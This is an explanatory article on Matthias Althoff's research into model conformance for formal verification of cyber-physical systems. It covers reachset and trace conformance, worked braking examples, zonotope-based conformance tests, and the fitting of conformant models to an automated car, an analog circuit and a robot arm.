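# Matthias Althoff on model conformance: when proofs about a model hold for the real system

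## Why a proof about a model needs conformance (2012 to 2016)

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its requirements. Engineers use it for machines that can hurt people, such as automated cars and industrial robots. A proof has to be about something mathematical, so engineers model the car as a set of equations describing how it moves. They then prove properties of those equations. Conformance is the relation that must hold between the model and the car for the proof to apply to the car.

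Matthias Althoff has been professor of cyber-physical systems (machines whose computing and physical motion depend closely on each other) at the Technical University of Munich since 2013. The TUM page *Prof. Dr. Matthias Althoff* lists formal methods for guaranteeing safety as a main focus of his research. He began working on conformance in 2012 as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and has continued with colleagues in Munich, at Bosch and elsewhere.

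In *Blick in die Zukunft* (2022), an article in the university's research magazine *Faszination Forschung*, Althoff says that testing alone is not enough to make an autonomous vehicle safe. Bends, lane widths, speeds and numbers of other cars combine into far more situations than anybody could drive through.

### Models, reachable sets and safety

The target system is the real machine, or a detailed simulation used in its place, for which one wants a guarantee. The model is the simpler description used in the proof. It has to be simple because verification algorithms can't handle too much detail.

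Most engineering models are deterministic, so they predict exactly one behaviour for a given starting point and input. Engineers usually fit such a model to data by making its average prediction error small. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that a model fitted this way describes the system well on average but puts no bound on how far the system may deviate from it. Average error is the wrong measure for safety, because a car that brakes as predicted on most days can still hit something when the road is wet.

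The remedy is nondeterminism, the freedom of a model to behave in several ways under the same input. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write such a model, leaving aside its fixed parameters, as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),  yₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),  wₖ ∈ W.

Here x is the internal state at step k (position and speed, say), u is the input (the brake command) and y is the output an observer can measure. The term w stands for whatever the modeller does not know, such as gusts, worn tyres and physics left out of f. The modeller assumes only that w stays inside a bounded uncertainty set W. The larger W is, the more behaviours the model allows.

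Pick one value of w at every step, run the model, and the outputs over time form a trace. Different choices of w give different traces, usually infinitely many. The reachable set at time t collects the outputs of all of them at that moment:

Reachₜ(M, u) = { τ(t) : τ is a trace of M under the input u }.

A safety property specifies a set of unsafe outputs Bₜ for each time t, such as the stretch of road that another car might occupy, and requires the system never to enter it. The model is safe if Reachₜ(M, u) and Bₜ have no point in common at any t. Checking whether these sets overlap avoids the impossible task of checking infinitely many traces one by one.

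Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed, so verification tools compute an overapproximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set does not intersect Bₜ, neither does the exact set, so the tools detect every collision that is possible in the model. They occasionally raise a false alarm, when only the surplus part of the larger set intersects Bₜ. However, no refinement of the algorithm will find a collision that is possible for the real car but not in the model.

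### An illustration: a car and a wall

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes for a wall 30 m ahead. In *Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles for Coordinated Evasive Maneuvers* (2010), Althoff, Althoff and colleagues rightly call the reachable set of a braking car trivial to compute, since the gentlest and the hardest possible braking give the two ends of the range. With a constant deceleration a, the car has covered 20t − ½at² metres after t seconds, and it stops after 20²/(2a) metres.

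The engineers have seen decelerations between 7 and 8 m/s², so their model allows any deceleration in that range. The model stops in 25 to 28.6 m, before the wall at 30 m, so the proof that the model is safe is correct.

When it rains, the real car can brake at only 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 m to stop and hits the wall at about 6 m/s. The mismatch is visible before the impact. Two seconds after the brakes engage, the car is at 28 m, outside the model's reachable set of 24 to 26 m.

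If the model can instead brake at anything from 6 to 8 m/s², and 6 m/s² is the weakest the real car will brake, the reachable set after two seconds runs from 24 to 28 m. It contains the car's position then and at every other moment, so this model is conformant. The set eventually reaches 33.3 m, which is past the wall, so the attempted safety proof fails, as it should when the real car could hit the wall.

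A more cautious engineer might allow decelerations of 3 to 8 m/s². That model is also conformant, since it contains everything the 6-to-8 model contains. But it allows stopping distances of up to 66.7 m, twice what the real car needs in the wet, so the engineer can prove much less with it. For example, the engineer cannot prove that the car will stop before a wall 40 m or 60 m away, although the real car would stop well short of either.

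Any model can be made conformant by adding enough nondeterminism, but it is hard to do this and still be able to verify anything. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, illustrate this with a row of models with shrinking reachable sets. The largest set overlaps the unsafe region, and the smallest fails to contain everything the real system does. They regard the model with just enough nondeterminism to conform as optimal.

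"Just enough" has a clear meaning when one number is uncertain, but not when several are. Hartung, Hess and colleagues (2017), in *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models*, note that a car's deviation from its predicted position can be explained by disturbing either the velocity or the acceleration in the equations, and that neither is clearly the better choice. They conclude that there is no unique best model, only a family of minimal models that put the uncertainty in different places. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, write that the choice among them depends on what the model is for, including which verification algorithm will use it.

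### The comparison of 2012

Althoff came to the problem because he wanted an automated car to verify each planned manoeuvre while driving, before carrying it out. That left time only for a crude model. Althoff and John Dolan, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, state at the outset of *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models…* (2012) that the result of verification "can only be as good as the model describing the real behavior".

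The crude model was a bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one and ignores body roll. It has six state variables: two position coordinates, heading, turning rate, speed, and slip angle (the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves). The target system was a simulation of a BMW 320i with 28 state variables, covering the suspension, the load and spin of each wheel, and nonlinear tyre forces. Both models followed the same planned path under the same controller.

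Althoff and Dolan wanted the reachable set of the bicycle model to contain everything the detailed model could do, a property they called "behavior inclusion". They could not compare the two models' reachable sets directly, because no algorithm could handle the detailed model. Instead, they searched simulations of the detailed model for states outside the bicycle model's reachable set. For each of three violent manoeuvres (an evasive lane change with braking, a double lane change, and a corner), they grew a tree of simulation runs with a search method that favours unexplored states, trying all 64 combinations of extreme sensor noise and extreme road friction at each step. Whenever they found a state outside the set, they enlarged the disturbance on the variable responsible and recomputed the set.

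When the bicycle model treated friction as uncertain, it needed only one disturbance, up to 1 m/s² of extra slowing. This accounts for tyre drag, which slows the car at large slip angles and is missing from the bicycle model. With friction fixed at a middle value, the model also needed a disturbance of up to 0.15 radians per second in either direction on the slip angle. In both cases, the set of starting states was enlarged by 5% in each direction. For the double lane change, which lasts 5.48 seconds, the reachable set took 2.97 seconds to compute with fixed friction and 8.93 seconds with uncertain friction. A single run of the detailed simulation took 7.14 seconds.

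This was good evidence that a small amount of nondeterminism can make up for 22 missing variables, but weaker evidence of safety. Althoff and Dolan enlarged the disturbances until the reachable sets contained the simulated states of these three manoeuvres, so the fit is not an independent test, and a fourth manoeuvre might have produced states outside the sets. They also replaced each reachable set with an enclosing box before checking, so the check could miss a state that was outside the set but inside the box. The target system was itself a simulation, and they planned to try the method on a real vehicle next.

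Althoff and Dolan's *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014) presents a method for verifying the safety of automated vehicles as they drive, and includes test drives in a Cadillac. It guarantees safety "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors". It openly lists the assumptions that the models enclose all relevant real behaviour and that the sensors detect every relevant road user. The guarantee for the real vehicle depends on the first assumption, but nobody had yet written down exactly what that assumption meant.

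### The definition of 2016 and what follows from it

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, wrote it down. Hendrik Roehm, Jens Oehlerking and Matthias Woehrle worked at Bosch, and Althoff was the fourth author. Their setting is the hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden switches from one mode to another. Write S for the target system and M for the model. M is reachset-conformant to S if, for every input u and every time t ≥ 0,

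Reachₜ(S, u) ⊆ Reachₜ(M, u).

In words: whatever output the system can produce at a given moment, the model can produce at that moment too.

Safety properties then carry over from M to S. Suppose verification has shown that Reachₜ(M, u) and Bₜ do not intersect. Every output that S can reach at time t lies in Reachₜ(M, u), so none lies in Bₜ, and S is also safe. The argument depends only on which outputs S can reach at time t, not on how it reaches them. Roehm and colleagues could therefore use a weaker relation than trace conformance, the older requirement that the model reproduce every trace of the system from beginning to end.

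The conclusion still holds if the tool overapproximates, meaning it computes a set larger than Reachₜ(M, u), and this larger set misses Bₜ. But people often establish conformance by comparing measurements with a computed set, and a model can then pass even though its exact reachable set leaves out some of the measurements. Suppose a coarse algorithm gives 23 to 29 m for the 7-to-8 braking model after two seconds, where the exact range is 24 to 26 m. The wet car at 28 m passes the check. If the engineer then uses a sharper algorithm for the safety proof, the proof again leaves out the wet car. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) therefore requires the verification algorithm to be the same as the one used to establish conformance, or to overapproximate even more.

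No relation weaker than reachset conformance transfers every safety property from the model to the system, as Roehm, Rausch and Althoff proved in 2022. For the proof, let the unsafe set Bₜ be everything outside the model's reachable set at time t. The model avoids Bₜ by definition. If every safety property transfers, the system avoids Bₜ too, so all its outputs lie inside the model's reachable set, which is what reachset conformance requires. In the braking example, the unsafe set after two seconds is every position outside 24 to 26 m. The 7-to-8 model avoids this set, but the wet car, at 28 m, is in it.

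Roehm and colleagues conclude that reachset conformance is the "natural choice" for transferring safety properties. This concerns the transfer of every safety property, since a single property may well hold for the system without conformance. If the wall were moved back to 40 m, both the 7-to-8 model and the wet car would stop in time, although the model still would not conform. The proof's conclusion would be true of the car only by luck, because nothing in the proof rules out a car that needs 41 m.

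A machine with a single fixed hazard does not need every safety property to transfer from the model, least of all one with an unsafe set as contrived as the one in the proof. Transferring every property matters much more for a car that verifies its manoeuvres on the road, because its unsafe set is wherever the surrounding traffic might be in the next few seconds. Whoever builds the model cannot know those sets in advance, and so needs a relation that works for all of them.

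In 2016 Roehm and colleagues complained that the step from model to real system "is often ignored or done in a non-formal way". The criticism was harsher by 2022, when the argument was that without a formally defined relation one cannot be sure that safety properties transfer, and that this "would make the formal verification effort useless". "Useless" is a little strong. An engineer who knew that the 7-to-8 model was right about dry roads could have used it there, though that knowledge would have had to come from somewhere other than the proof.

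Industry could treat conformance informally as long as little depended on proofs about models. Rausch and Oehlerking, both at Bosch, report that safety arguments in industrial practice rely mostly on data from the physical system, with models in supporting roles such as simulation and control design. But when a car carries out a manoeuvre because a proof has cleared it, the proof is the safety argument, so any mismatch between the model and the car leaves a gap in that argument.

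## Testing for conformance and comparing its definitions (2016 to 2019)

Reachset conformance must hold for every input at every moment, which nobody can check exhaustively on a real car. In 2016, Roehm and colleagues therefore tried to refute conformance rather than prove it. They searched for a moment at which the target system does something the model cannot do.

### The test of 2016

The test extends the comparison that Althoff and Dolan made in 2012. The tester picks an input and collects the target system's outputs at many moments, either by measuring the real machine or by running a detailed simulation. A reachability tool then computes an overapproximation of the model's reachable set at the same moments. If any collected output lies outside the computed set, the model is not conformant, because that set contains every output the model can produce.

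Since measurements contain errors, Roehm and colleagues count a point as a counterexample only if the true output must lie outside the set. Suppose the braking car's position sensor can be wrong by up to half a metre. After two seconds, the model with braking of 7 to 8 m/s² puts the car between 24 and 26 m. A reading of 26.3 m is not a counterexample, since the car may really be at 25.8 m, but a reading of 28 m is one, since the car must be at 27.5 m or beyond.

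With several outputs the check is harder. Althoff's reachability tool CORA, which the test uses, stores reachable sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric convex set, given by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₘ:

Z = { c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ : −1 ≤ λᵢ ≤ 1 }.

An exact check would compare the measured point with every face of the zonotope. A zonotope built from m vectors in n dimensions can have 2·C(m, n−1) faces, where C(m, n−1) is the number of ways to choose n−1 of the m vectors. Accurate reachability analysis sometimes produces more than 1,000 vectors, which in six dimensions can mean over 16 trillion faces.

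Roehm and colleagues instead compare the point with the zonotope along a limited number of directions. For a direction d of length 1, a measured output y and a measurement error of at most e, the true output lies outside Z if

|d·(y − c)| > |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₘ| + e.

The left side is the distance from the centre to the measurement in the direction d. The sum on the right is how far the zonotope extends in that direction. One direction in which the inequality holds is enough to refute the model, so trying more directions finds more counterexamples but takes longer.

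Althoff and Dolan's enclosing boxes are the special case in which the only directions are the coordinate axes. Boxes work badly when the outputs depend on each other, because they include combinations the model cannot produce. After two seconds, the braking model is at 24 m and doing 4 m/s if it brakes as hard as it can, and at 26 m and doing 6 m/s if it brakes as gently as it can. It cannot be at 24 m and doing 6 m/s, but the box contains that combination because each number is within its own range. Checking a diagonal direction detects the mismatch, since position minus speed, taken as plain numbers, is always 20 in the model but 18 for a car with those values.

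### What a passed test is worth

A model that passes its tests may still not conform. The tester has tried only finitely many inputs, and the target system might respond differently the next time it receives one of them. A test can also miss a counterexample that lies inside the overapproximation but outside the exact set. Passing more tests raises confidence in the model but does not prove conformance.

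If all recorded outputs lie in the computed set, a safety proof that uses this set or a larger one holds for every recorded case. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, describes the purpose of the check as making sure that verification results transfer to "all previous observations". Engineers can therefore record a car on an empty test track and later check whether those same runs would have avoided a new hazard, such as a lorry. The proof does not cover a second drive of the same manoeuvre in a stronger wind.

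Even this limited guarantee needs a stricter check than the one from 2016, which accepts the model when measurement error leaves the result in doubt. This is appropriate when trying to refute a model, because it avoids false counterexamples. To transfer safety, the measurement and its whole margin of error must lie inside the set that the proof uses.

### The experiment with two car models

Roehm and colleagues tried the test on the pair of models from 2012, the 28-variable simulation and the six-variable bicycle model. They generated 5,000 random manoeuvres, each lasting two seconds at 15 m/s. Running the detailed model on all of them would have taken too much computation, so they used the bicycle model to choose a few. They kept adding whichever manoeuvre most enlarged the region covered by the bicycle model's reachable sets, and stopped after four, when they had covered 96% of what all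 5,000 would cover.

Roehm and colleagues tried 257 values for each of the bicycle model's two disturbances, on slip angle and speed, and recorded which combinations the test refuted. At each of about 3,500 moments, they compared 70 simulated outputs with the reachable set. The box check used six directions. Three finer checks used 600 directions each, the first spread over pairs of variables, the second over triples, and the third over all six variables at once.

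All three finer checks refuted more models than the check with boxes did, and they performed about equally well. The check with boxes had therefore passed models that do not conform, which is a good reason to distrust a pass from a coarse check, including the one from 2012.

The selection of manoeuvres was less convincing. The four chosen manoeuvres did well compared with several random sets of four, but one random set refuted more models, which only the finer checks revealed. Roehm and colleagues note that their selection does not use the target system's dynamics. It favours manoeuvres that take the model into new states, but counterexamples occur where the model is wrong, and the model alone is not enough to identify those places.

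### Sine waves and constants

Earlier work on hybrid systems mostly used trace conformance, which compares whole traces. Roehm and colleagues show how much the two relations can differ, using a system whose state moves around a circle of radius 0.5. (The printed equation sets the squared radius to 0.5, but it should be 0.25.) The output is one coordinate of the state, so every trace is a sine wave of amplitude 0.5. The model starts at any value between −1 and 1 and keeps that value.

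At every moment the system's output can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model's can be anything from −1 to 1, so the model is reachset-conformant. But it is not trace-conformant, because all its traces are constant and none of the system's are.

A proof that the model's output never exceeds 1 also holds for the system. A proof that an output stays positive if it starts positive does not carry over, because this property holds for the model's constant outputs but fails for the system's sine waves.

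Reachset conformance allows different traces of the model to match the system at different moments, whereas trace conformance requires a single trace to match throughout. This makes trace conformance harder to check. A tester can check reachset conformance separately at each moment, even in parallel, but for trace conformance must find one sequence of disturbances that explains the whole recording. No algorithm can do this for all hybrid automata, but it can still be easy in practice. Rausch and Oehlerking report that for their model of an automated car, they only had to check whether numbers lay in intervals.

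### The survey of 2019

Roehm, Oehlerking, Woehrle and Althoff then surveyed the whole field in *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). The article compares the definitions of conformance and the algorithms for checking it, gives guidance on which relation to select, and discusses how to choose test inputs. Rausch and Oehlerking's project report of December 2018 contains a long survey chapter that was then under review at the same journal. The chapter sorts the relations into five families:

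| Relation | What has to match | What transfers to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | The outputs possible at each moment | Safety properties and some temporal properties |
| Trace conformance | Each output trace as a whole | Safety and temporal properties of traces |
| Approximate trace conformance | Each output trace, within a tolerance | Relaxed versions of these properties |
| Simulation | States and outputs, step by step | The same as trace conformance, plus some properties of the choices still open to the system |
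| Approximate simulation | States step by step, outputs within a tolerance | Relaxed versions of these properties |

A temporal property concerns the order or timing of events, for example that a car starts braking within half a second of detecting an obstacle. Reachset conformance transfers such a property only if it can be written in reachset temporal logic, a language for statements about reachable sets over time. This logic goes back to *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* by Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues. Lützow and colleagues, citing the published survey, add that trace conformance transfers properties written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for properties of single traces, and that simulation conformance also transfers properties of the internal states.

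Different writers also call trace conformance language inclusion, refinement, implementation relation, hybrid input-output conformance or behavioural inclusion. Althoff and Dolan, however, used "behavior inclusion" in 2012 for a comparison of reachable sets.

Simulation implies trace conformance, which implies reachset conformance. For deterministic systems with a single initial state, all three are equivalent. The survey chapter shows the difference between simulation and trace conformance with two models that move along a curve and can change course every half period. In the first model, the next course is fixed in advance, while in the second it is fixed only at the moment of the change. Both models produce the same output traces, so each is trace-conformant to the other. But the first cannot simulate the second, because it has no state in which both courses are still possible.

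Rausch and Oehlerking recommend choosing a conformance relation first by whether one wants to prove conformance or test it. For a proof, they recommend a simulation relation or its approximate version, since no method proves the other relations directly. Such a proof requires the equations of both systems and works only for small models. For a test, they recommend reachset conformance for safety properties, trace conformance for temporal properties, and approximate trace conformance when the outputs of model and system are bound to differ somewhat.

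This advice is sensible, but it leaves little choice when the system is a real car. Nobody has the car's exact equations, and its internal states are usually impossible to measure in full, so a simulation relation cannot be established and conformance can only be tested. For safety, the stricter relations would then reject usable models without any added benefit.

### Tolerating a distance

Reachset conformance assumes that the model is nondeterministic, but engineers in industry rarely build such models. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues at Arizona State University and Toyota start from this fact in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), noting that engineers who design in tools such as Simulink use a series of increasingly detailed deterministic models. A deterministic model rarely reproduces the outputs of a more detailed one exactly, so it makes more sense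 to measure how far apart the outputs are.

Their measure allows for differences in both time and value. Two traces are (τ, ε)-close if, for every moment on either trace, the other has a value within ε at most τ earlier or later. The tolerance in time matters when outputs jump. If a gearbox changes down a tenth of a second later than its model, the two briefly differ by a whole gear, though nothing serious is wrong. With τ = 0.1 s, they still count as close.

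A search program tests two systems by looking for the initial conditions and input that drive their outputs furthest apart. It only has to run the systems, so both can be black boxes. This is an advantage for companies whose models exist only as compiled programs, because the 2016 test needs the model's equations in a form that a reachability tool can handle.

Abbas and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough to test whether the real system meets its requirements. One reason they give is that people never write down much of what they expect from a complex machine. If the machine stays close to a model that engineers trust, it is likely to meet those unwritten expectations too.

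Properties transfer from the model to the system only in a relaxed form. Rausch and Oehlerking give the example of a model whose speed stays above 10 between times 1 and 3. This guarantees only that the speed of a (τ, ε)-close system stays above 10 − ε between times 1 + τ and 3 − τ. To show that the system has the original property, one has to prove a stronger one for the model.

In the braking example, a deterministic model that brakes at 7.5 m/s² stops after 26.7 m, while the wet car stops after 33.3 m. The model and the car are close with ε = 6.7 m and no tolerance in time. A proof that the model always stays at least 6.7 m away from an obstacle would therefore show that the wet car does not hit it. But the 6.7 m margin applies from the first instant, when the car and the model are still in almost the same place. The reachable set of a nondeterministic model can instead be narrow at first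 and widen as the uncertainty grows. Rausch and Oehlerking say more generally that a bound on distance gives very conservative guarantees for verification, or none.

In *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation* (2016), Mohaqeqi and Mousavi extend closeness to systems with discrete actions. They also show that the error margins add up when one model conforms to a second and the second to a third. Set inclusion has no error margins, but each model in such a chain must be at least as nondeterministic as the one before.

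Closeness can also scramble the order of events, since each moment may shift by up to τ independently of the others. In 2015, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, one of Abbas's co-authors at Toyota, worked with Rupak Majumdar and Vinayak Prabhu to propose a stricter relation based on the Skorokhod metric. This metric measures how much one has to stretch or compress time, without reordering anything, to bring two traces together. Because the relation preserves order, it transfers a rich class of timed properties, again in relaxed form. However, a checker has to consider how the traces line up over time instead of treating each moment separately. A single bound also covers both time and value, so the result depends on the units, such as metres or millimetres.

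Approximate simulation also tolerates a distance between outputs, but it relates individual states, whereas closeness compares entire trajectories. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) connects the two. Working with states is attractive because a suitable function of the two systems' states can certify the relation, much as a Lyapunov function certifies that a system is stable. Finding such a function requires the equations of both systems.

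### Which inputs to try, and when to stop

The result of a conformance test depends on the inputs, whichever relation is tested. A finite set of test inputs can prove conformance for a discrete system with a known limit on its number of states. A car has a continuum of states, so no finite set of inputs can prove its conformance without further assumptions.

Rausch and Oehlerking describe two main strategies. One is to spread the tests out, as Roehm and colleagues did when they selected four manoeuvres. Spreading out the inputs is not enough, because many different inputs may lead to similar states. Ideally, the tests would cover all combinations of states of the model and the target system, but the target system's states are usually unknown or too numerous.

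The other strategy uses an optimisation algorithm to search for inputs that make the system violate conformance. After each test, the algorithm measures how close the system came to a violation and uses the result to choose the next input. For reachset conformance, the measure can be the distance from the system's output to the boundary of the model's reachable set. This strategy makes better use of the target system than selection by coverage does, because every run gives information about where the model is weak. The search can still miss violations, so the survey chapter suggests combining the two strategies.

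Neither strategy determines when to stop testing. Rausch and Oehlerking write that any stopping criterion needs assumptions about the systems under test, and that deciding when a model has been tested enough takes political and societal discussion as well as statistics. The chapter lists coverage criteria and the generation of test inputs among the open questions. It does not cover probabilistic models, where statistics can do more. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) presents a test for these models with provable confidence levels.

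### Checking while the system runs

Testing beforehand can never be complete, but one can keep checking conformance afterwards. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex (2016) generates a monitor from a verified model. Rausch and Oehlerking describe the monitor as checking measured samples for trace conformance with the model. Diagnostic software used in industry already does something similar. It compares measurements with the predictions of a deterministic model and reports a fault if they differ too much.

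A monitor checks the actual drive, including weather that no test anticipated, but it gives no advance warning. Suppose a monitor checks the wet car as it brakes for the wall 30 m ahead, using the 7-to-8 model and the sensor with an error of up to half a metre. If the sensor happens to read correctly, the monitor can establish a mismatch after about one second. By then the car is 13 m from the wall and still moving at 14 m/s. It needs over 16 m to stop on the wet road, so the alarm is correct but comes too late for braking to prevent a collision. A monitor protects the car only if a safe alternative remains when the alarm is raised, and proving that the alternative is safe requires a model that is correct for wet roads.

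## Fitting models to real cars, robots and circuits (2017 to 2024)

When a model failed a conformance test, Althoff and Dolan (2012) repaired it by hand, enlarging a disturbance whenever they found a simulated state outside the reachable set. Over the following decade, Althoff and his colleagues automated this repair. In *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, a dissertation that Althoff supervised, Liu (2024) describes the procedure as adding uncertainties to the model, measuring the real system, and adapting the uncertainties until the model conforms.

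The reachable sets also have to stay small, so the task becomes an optimisation problem of finding the model with the smallest reachable sets that still enclose every measurement.

### Measuring the distance to conformance

A yes-or-no test is little help in this search because it gives the same answer whether a model misses a measurement by a millimetre or by ten metres. In their 2022 study, Roehm and colleagues therefore introduced a robustness measure, the signed distance of a measurement from the nearest edge of the reachable set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The wet car from the braking example is at 28 m after two seconds. The 7-to-8 model's set ends at 26 m, so its robustness is −2 m. The 6-to-8 model's set ends at 28 m, so its robustness is zero. The overcautious 3-to-8 model's set runs from 24 to 34 m, so its robustness is 4 m.

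For a zonotope Z with centre c and vectors g₁ to gₘ, the robustness of an output y is

ρ(Z, y) = min over d of [ d·(c − y) + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₘ| ],

where d runs over all directions of length 1. This is the comparison from the 2016 test, except that it keeps the size of the difference as well as its sign.

Two numbers then describe each candidate model. The conformance measure is the lowest robustness of any measurement, and it must not be negative. The verification measure is the volume of the reachable sets, averaged over time, and it should be as small as possible. The candidates differ only in a few parameters that bound the nondeterminism. In an example from Roehm and colleagues, a bouncing ball's acceleration may differ from −8.5 by up to p₁, and the ratio of its rebound speed to its impact speed may differ from 0.75 by up to p₂.

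Evaluating one combination of parameters takes a full reachability computation, so trying every combination would be too slow. Roehm and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which is designed to need few evaluations. The algorithm starts with some random combinations and computes both measures for each. It then fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to each measure. The model estimates the measure for every untried combination and how uncertain each estimate is. The algorithm uses these estimates to pick the most promising combination, evaluates it, updates the estimates and repeats. It stops when probably no remaining combination is conformant and has smaller sets.

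The result is therefore probably the smallest conformant model, though this isn't guaranteed. Errors in the estimates can make the sets larger than necessary, but they can't make a non-conformant model pass, because the algorithm directly compares each candidate it evaluates with the measurements. The method works for any hybrid model whose reachable sets a tool can compute.

### The automated Passat

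The measurements came from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which drove a Volkswagen Passat in automated mode through four manoeuvres: a single lane change, a lane change with a return after four seconds, a lane change with an immediate return, and a slalom. The car drove each manoeuvre five times at 10 m/s, with a lateral acceleration of at most 2 m/s². Runs averaged 14 seconds, with 100 measurements per second, and covered about 3 km in total. Roehm and colleagues reported a sensor error of 5 cm for position and half a degree for heading.

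Their model combined a six-variable bicycle model with the controller that steers the car back towards its planned path. It had three adjustable disturbances, one on each position coordinate and one on the turning rate. The optimised model's reachable sets were at most 0.22 m wide laterally and 0.47 m longitudinally. The controller helps keep them this narrow by correcting deviations before they add up, whereas the braking example has no such correction. Roehm and colleagues consider these widths small enough for all the driving tasks they studied. They note that a lateral uncertainty of more than half a metre could put the car in the next lane.

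The search also showed that the model could conform with less disturbance on the turning rate if it had more on the lateral position, and vice versa. The models along this trade-off are the family of minimal models that Hartung and colleagues described in 2017. Minimising the volume of the sets is one way to choose among them.

Roehm and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of reachset conformance for a real autonomous vehicle. However, they used all 20 runs for the fit, so the reachable sets contain them as expected, and no runs were left for testing. The driving was also too gentle to provide evidence about an emergency swerve or a wet road. The model's assumed friction coefficient of 0.8 would allow a lateral acceleration of almost 8 m/s², so the manoeuvres used about a quarter of the available grip.

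A safety proof that uses the fitted model covers these 20 runs, with at least 5 cm to spare for the sensor error. Roehm and colleagues call for more measurements for real applications, and they planned to record a wider range of manoeuvres.

### A circuit with two unseen inputs

Two years earlier, Kochdumper, Tarraf and colleagues had kept some of their data out of the fit in *Establishing Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Analog Circuits*. They modeled a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes in voltage through and damps fast ones. They started from two simplified models with linear equations in each mode. One had three modes and 2 state variables, down from 19 in the detailed description of the circuit, and the other had six modes.

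They fitted each model in two stages. First, they simulated the detailed description of the circuit and enlarged the disturbances in the simplified equations until the reachable sets contained the simulations, which covers the error from simplifying. Then they measured the real circuit and enlarged a second uncertainty, added to the computed values, until the sets also contained the measurements. This covers sensor noise and other differences between the circuit and its detailed description.

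In both stages, the algorithm checks the data points one by one. If a point lies outside the reachable set, the algorithm computes the shortest step from the set to the point and enlarges a box of uncertainties just enough to allow that step. It never shrinks a box, so the final box may not be the smallest possible, but the algorithm took only about 90 seconds for each model.

The fit used six input signals: constant voltages of 3 and 4 V, and sine waves with amplitudes of 3 and 4 V at 1 and 100 Hz. Both models also enclosed the measurements for two new signals, a 4 V sine wave at 10 Hz and a constant 4.5 V. The 4.5 V result is more impressive because that voltage is higher than any in the fit, but two signals are still a small test. Kochdumper and colleagues say their models cover manufacturing inaccuracies, among other things, but they measured only one circuit, which can't show how much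 others built to the same design would differ.

They then used the models to prove that the output stays above −1.5 V for 0.2 seconds under any input between 0 and 3 V, and concluded that the real circuit meets this specification. They word the specification to cover only recorded inputs, which is a severe limit because only two of the six signals in the fit, the constant 3 V and the slower 3 V wave, stay between 0 and 3 V for the whole 0.2 seconds. For every other input in that range, the conclusion depends on the model continuing to conform.

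### Designing a robot's controller together with its model

In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (2021), Liu, Schürmann and Althoff found a way to compute the exact smallest disturbances for models whose equations are linear and known. A later version appeared in 2023 as *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems*. In a linear model, the disturbances add their effect to the prediction made without them. Subtracting this prediction from each measurement leaves a deviation. The deviations that the model allows at a given time step are the same for every input, so a single set per time step has to contain the deviations from all test cases.

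Liu and colleagues fix the directions of the vectors that make up the disturbance zonotopes, so only the centres and the lengths of the vectors are unknown. The distance the reachable set extends from its centre in any direction is then a weighted sum of these lengths. The sum of the set's side lengths, which is used to measure its size, is also a weighted sum of them. The problem is therefore a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software can find the true optimum of such a problem, which the circuit algorithm could not guarantee.

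They tried this on a six-joint robot arm, recording its motion every 4 milliseconds for 33 minutes and 20 seconds. They treated every sampling moment as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 test cases for each joint, and the fit still took only seconds. But these test cases overlap almost completely, so they provide far less independent evidence than the same number of separate recordings would.

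The fit depended heavily on what the model included. The simplest of their six models described only the motion of the joint. The most detailed also included communication delays and the observer, the algorithm that estimates a joint's speed from its measured positions. For the first joint, the most detailed model's reachable sets were about fifteen times smaller than the simplest model's, because much of the apparent disturbance was ordinary behaviour that the simplest model left out.

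Liu and colleagues then optimised the controller gains, which determine how strongly the motors respond to a deviation, at the same time as the disturbances. They looked for the gains that would keep the arm closest to its planned path within the limits of the motors. They ran the arm with the new gains and checked whether the model conformed to the new data. If it did not, they added these data and repeated the optimisation.

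The models without the delay produced gains so high that the real arm became unstable. For the first joint, a model with neither delay nor observer gave a position gain about 27 times as high as the model with both did. The unstable motion then required so much nondeterminism that the next round of optimisation had no solution. When the model included both the delay and the observer, the procedure succeeded for all six joints at the first attempt.

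The failed models had conformed to all the test cases before the arm became unstable. The initial data came from an arm with moderate, manually tuned gains, and the new controller made it behave in ways those data did not include. Liu and colleagues also point out that, even with reachset conformance, a stable model does not guarantee a stable real system. Recording unstable behaviour in advance would be a poor remedy because it could endanger the robot and its operator.

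In *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, Gruber and Althoff also start from a model that conforms to a finite set of training data. They use it to build a safety filter, which can be added to any controller and changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Given what happened with the robot arm, the training data may not cover the situations that controller will bring the system into.

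### Robots that hit a board

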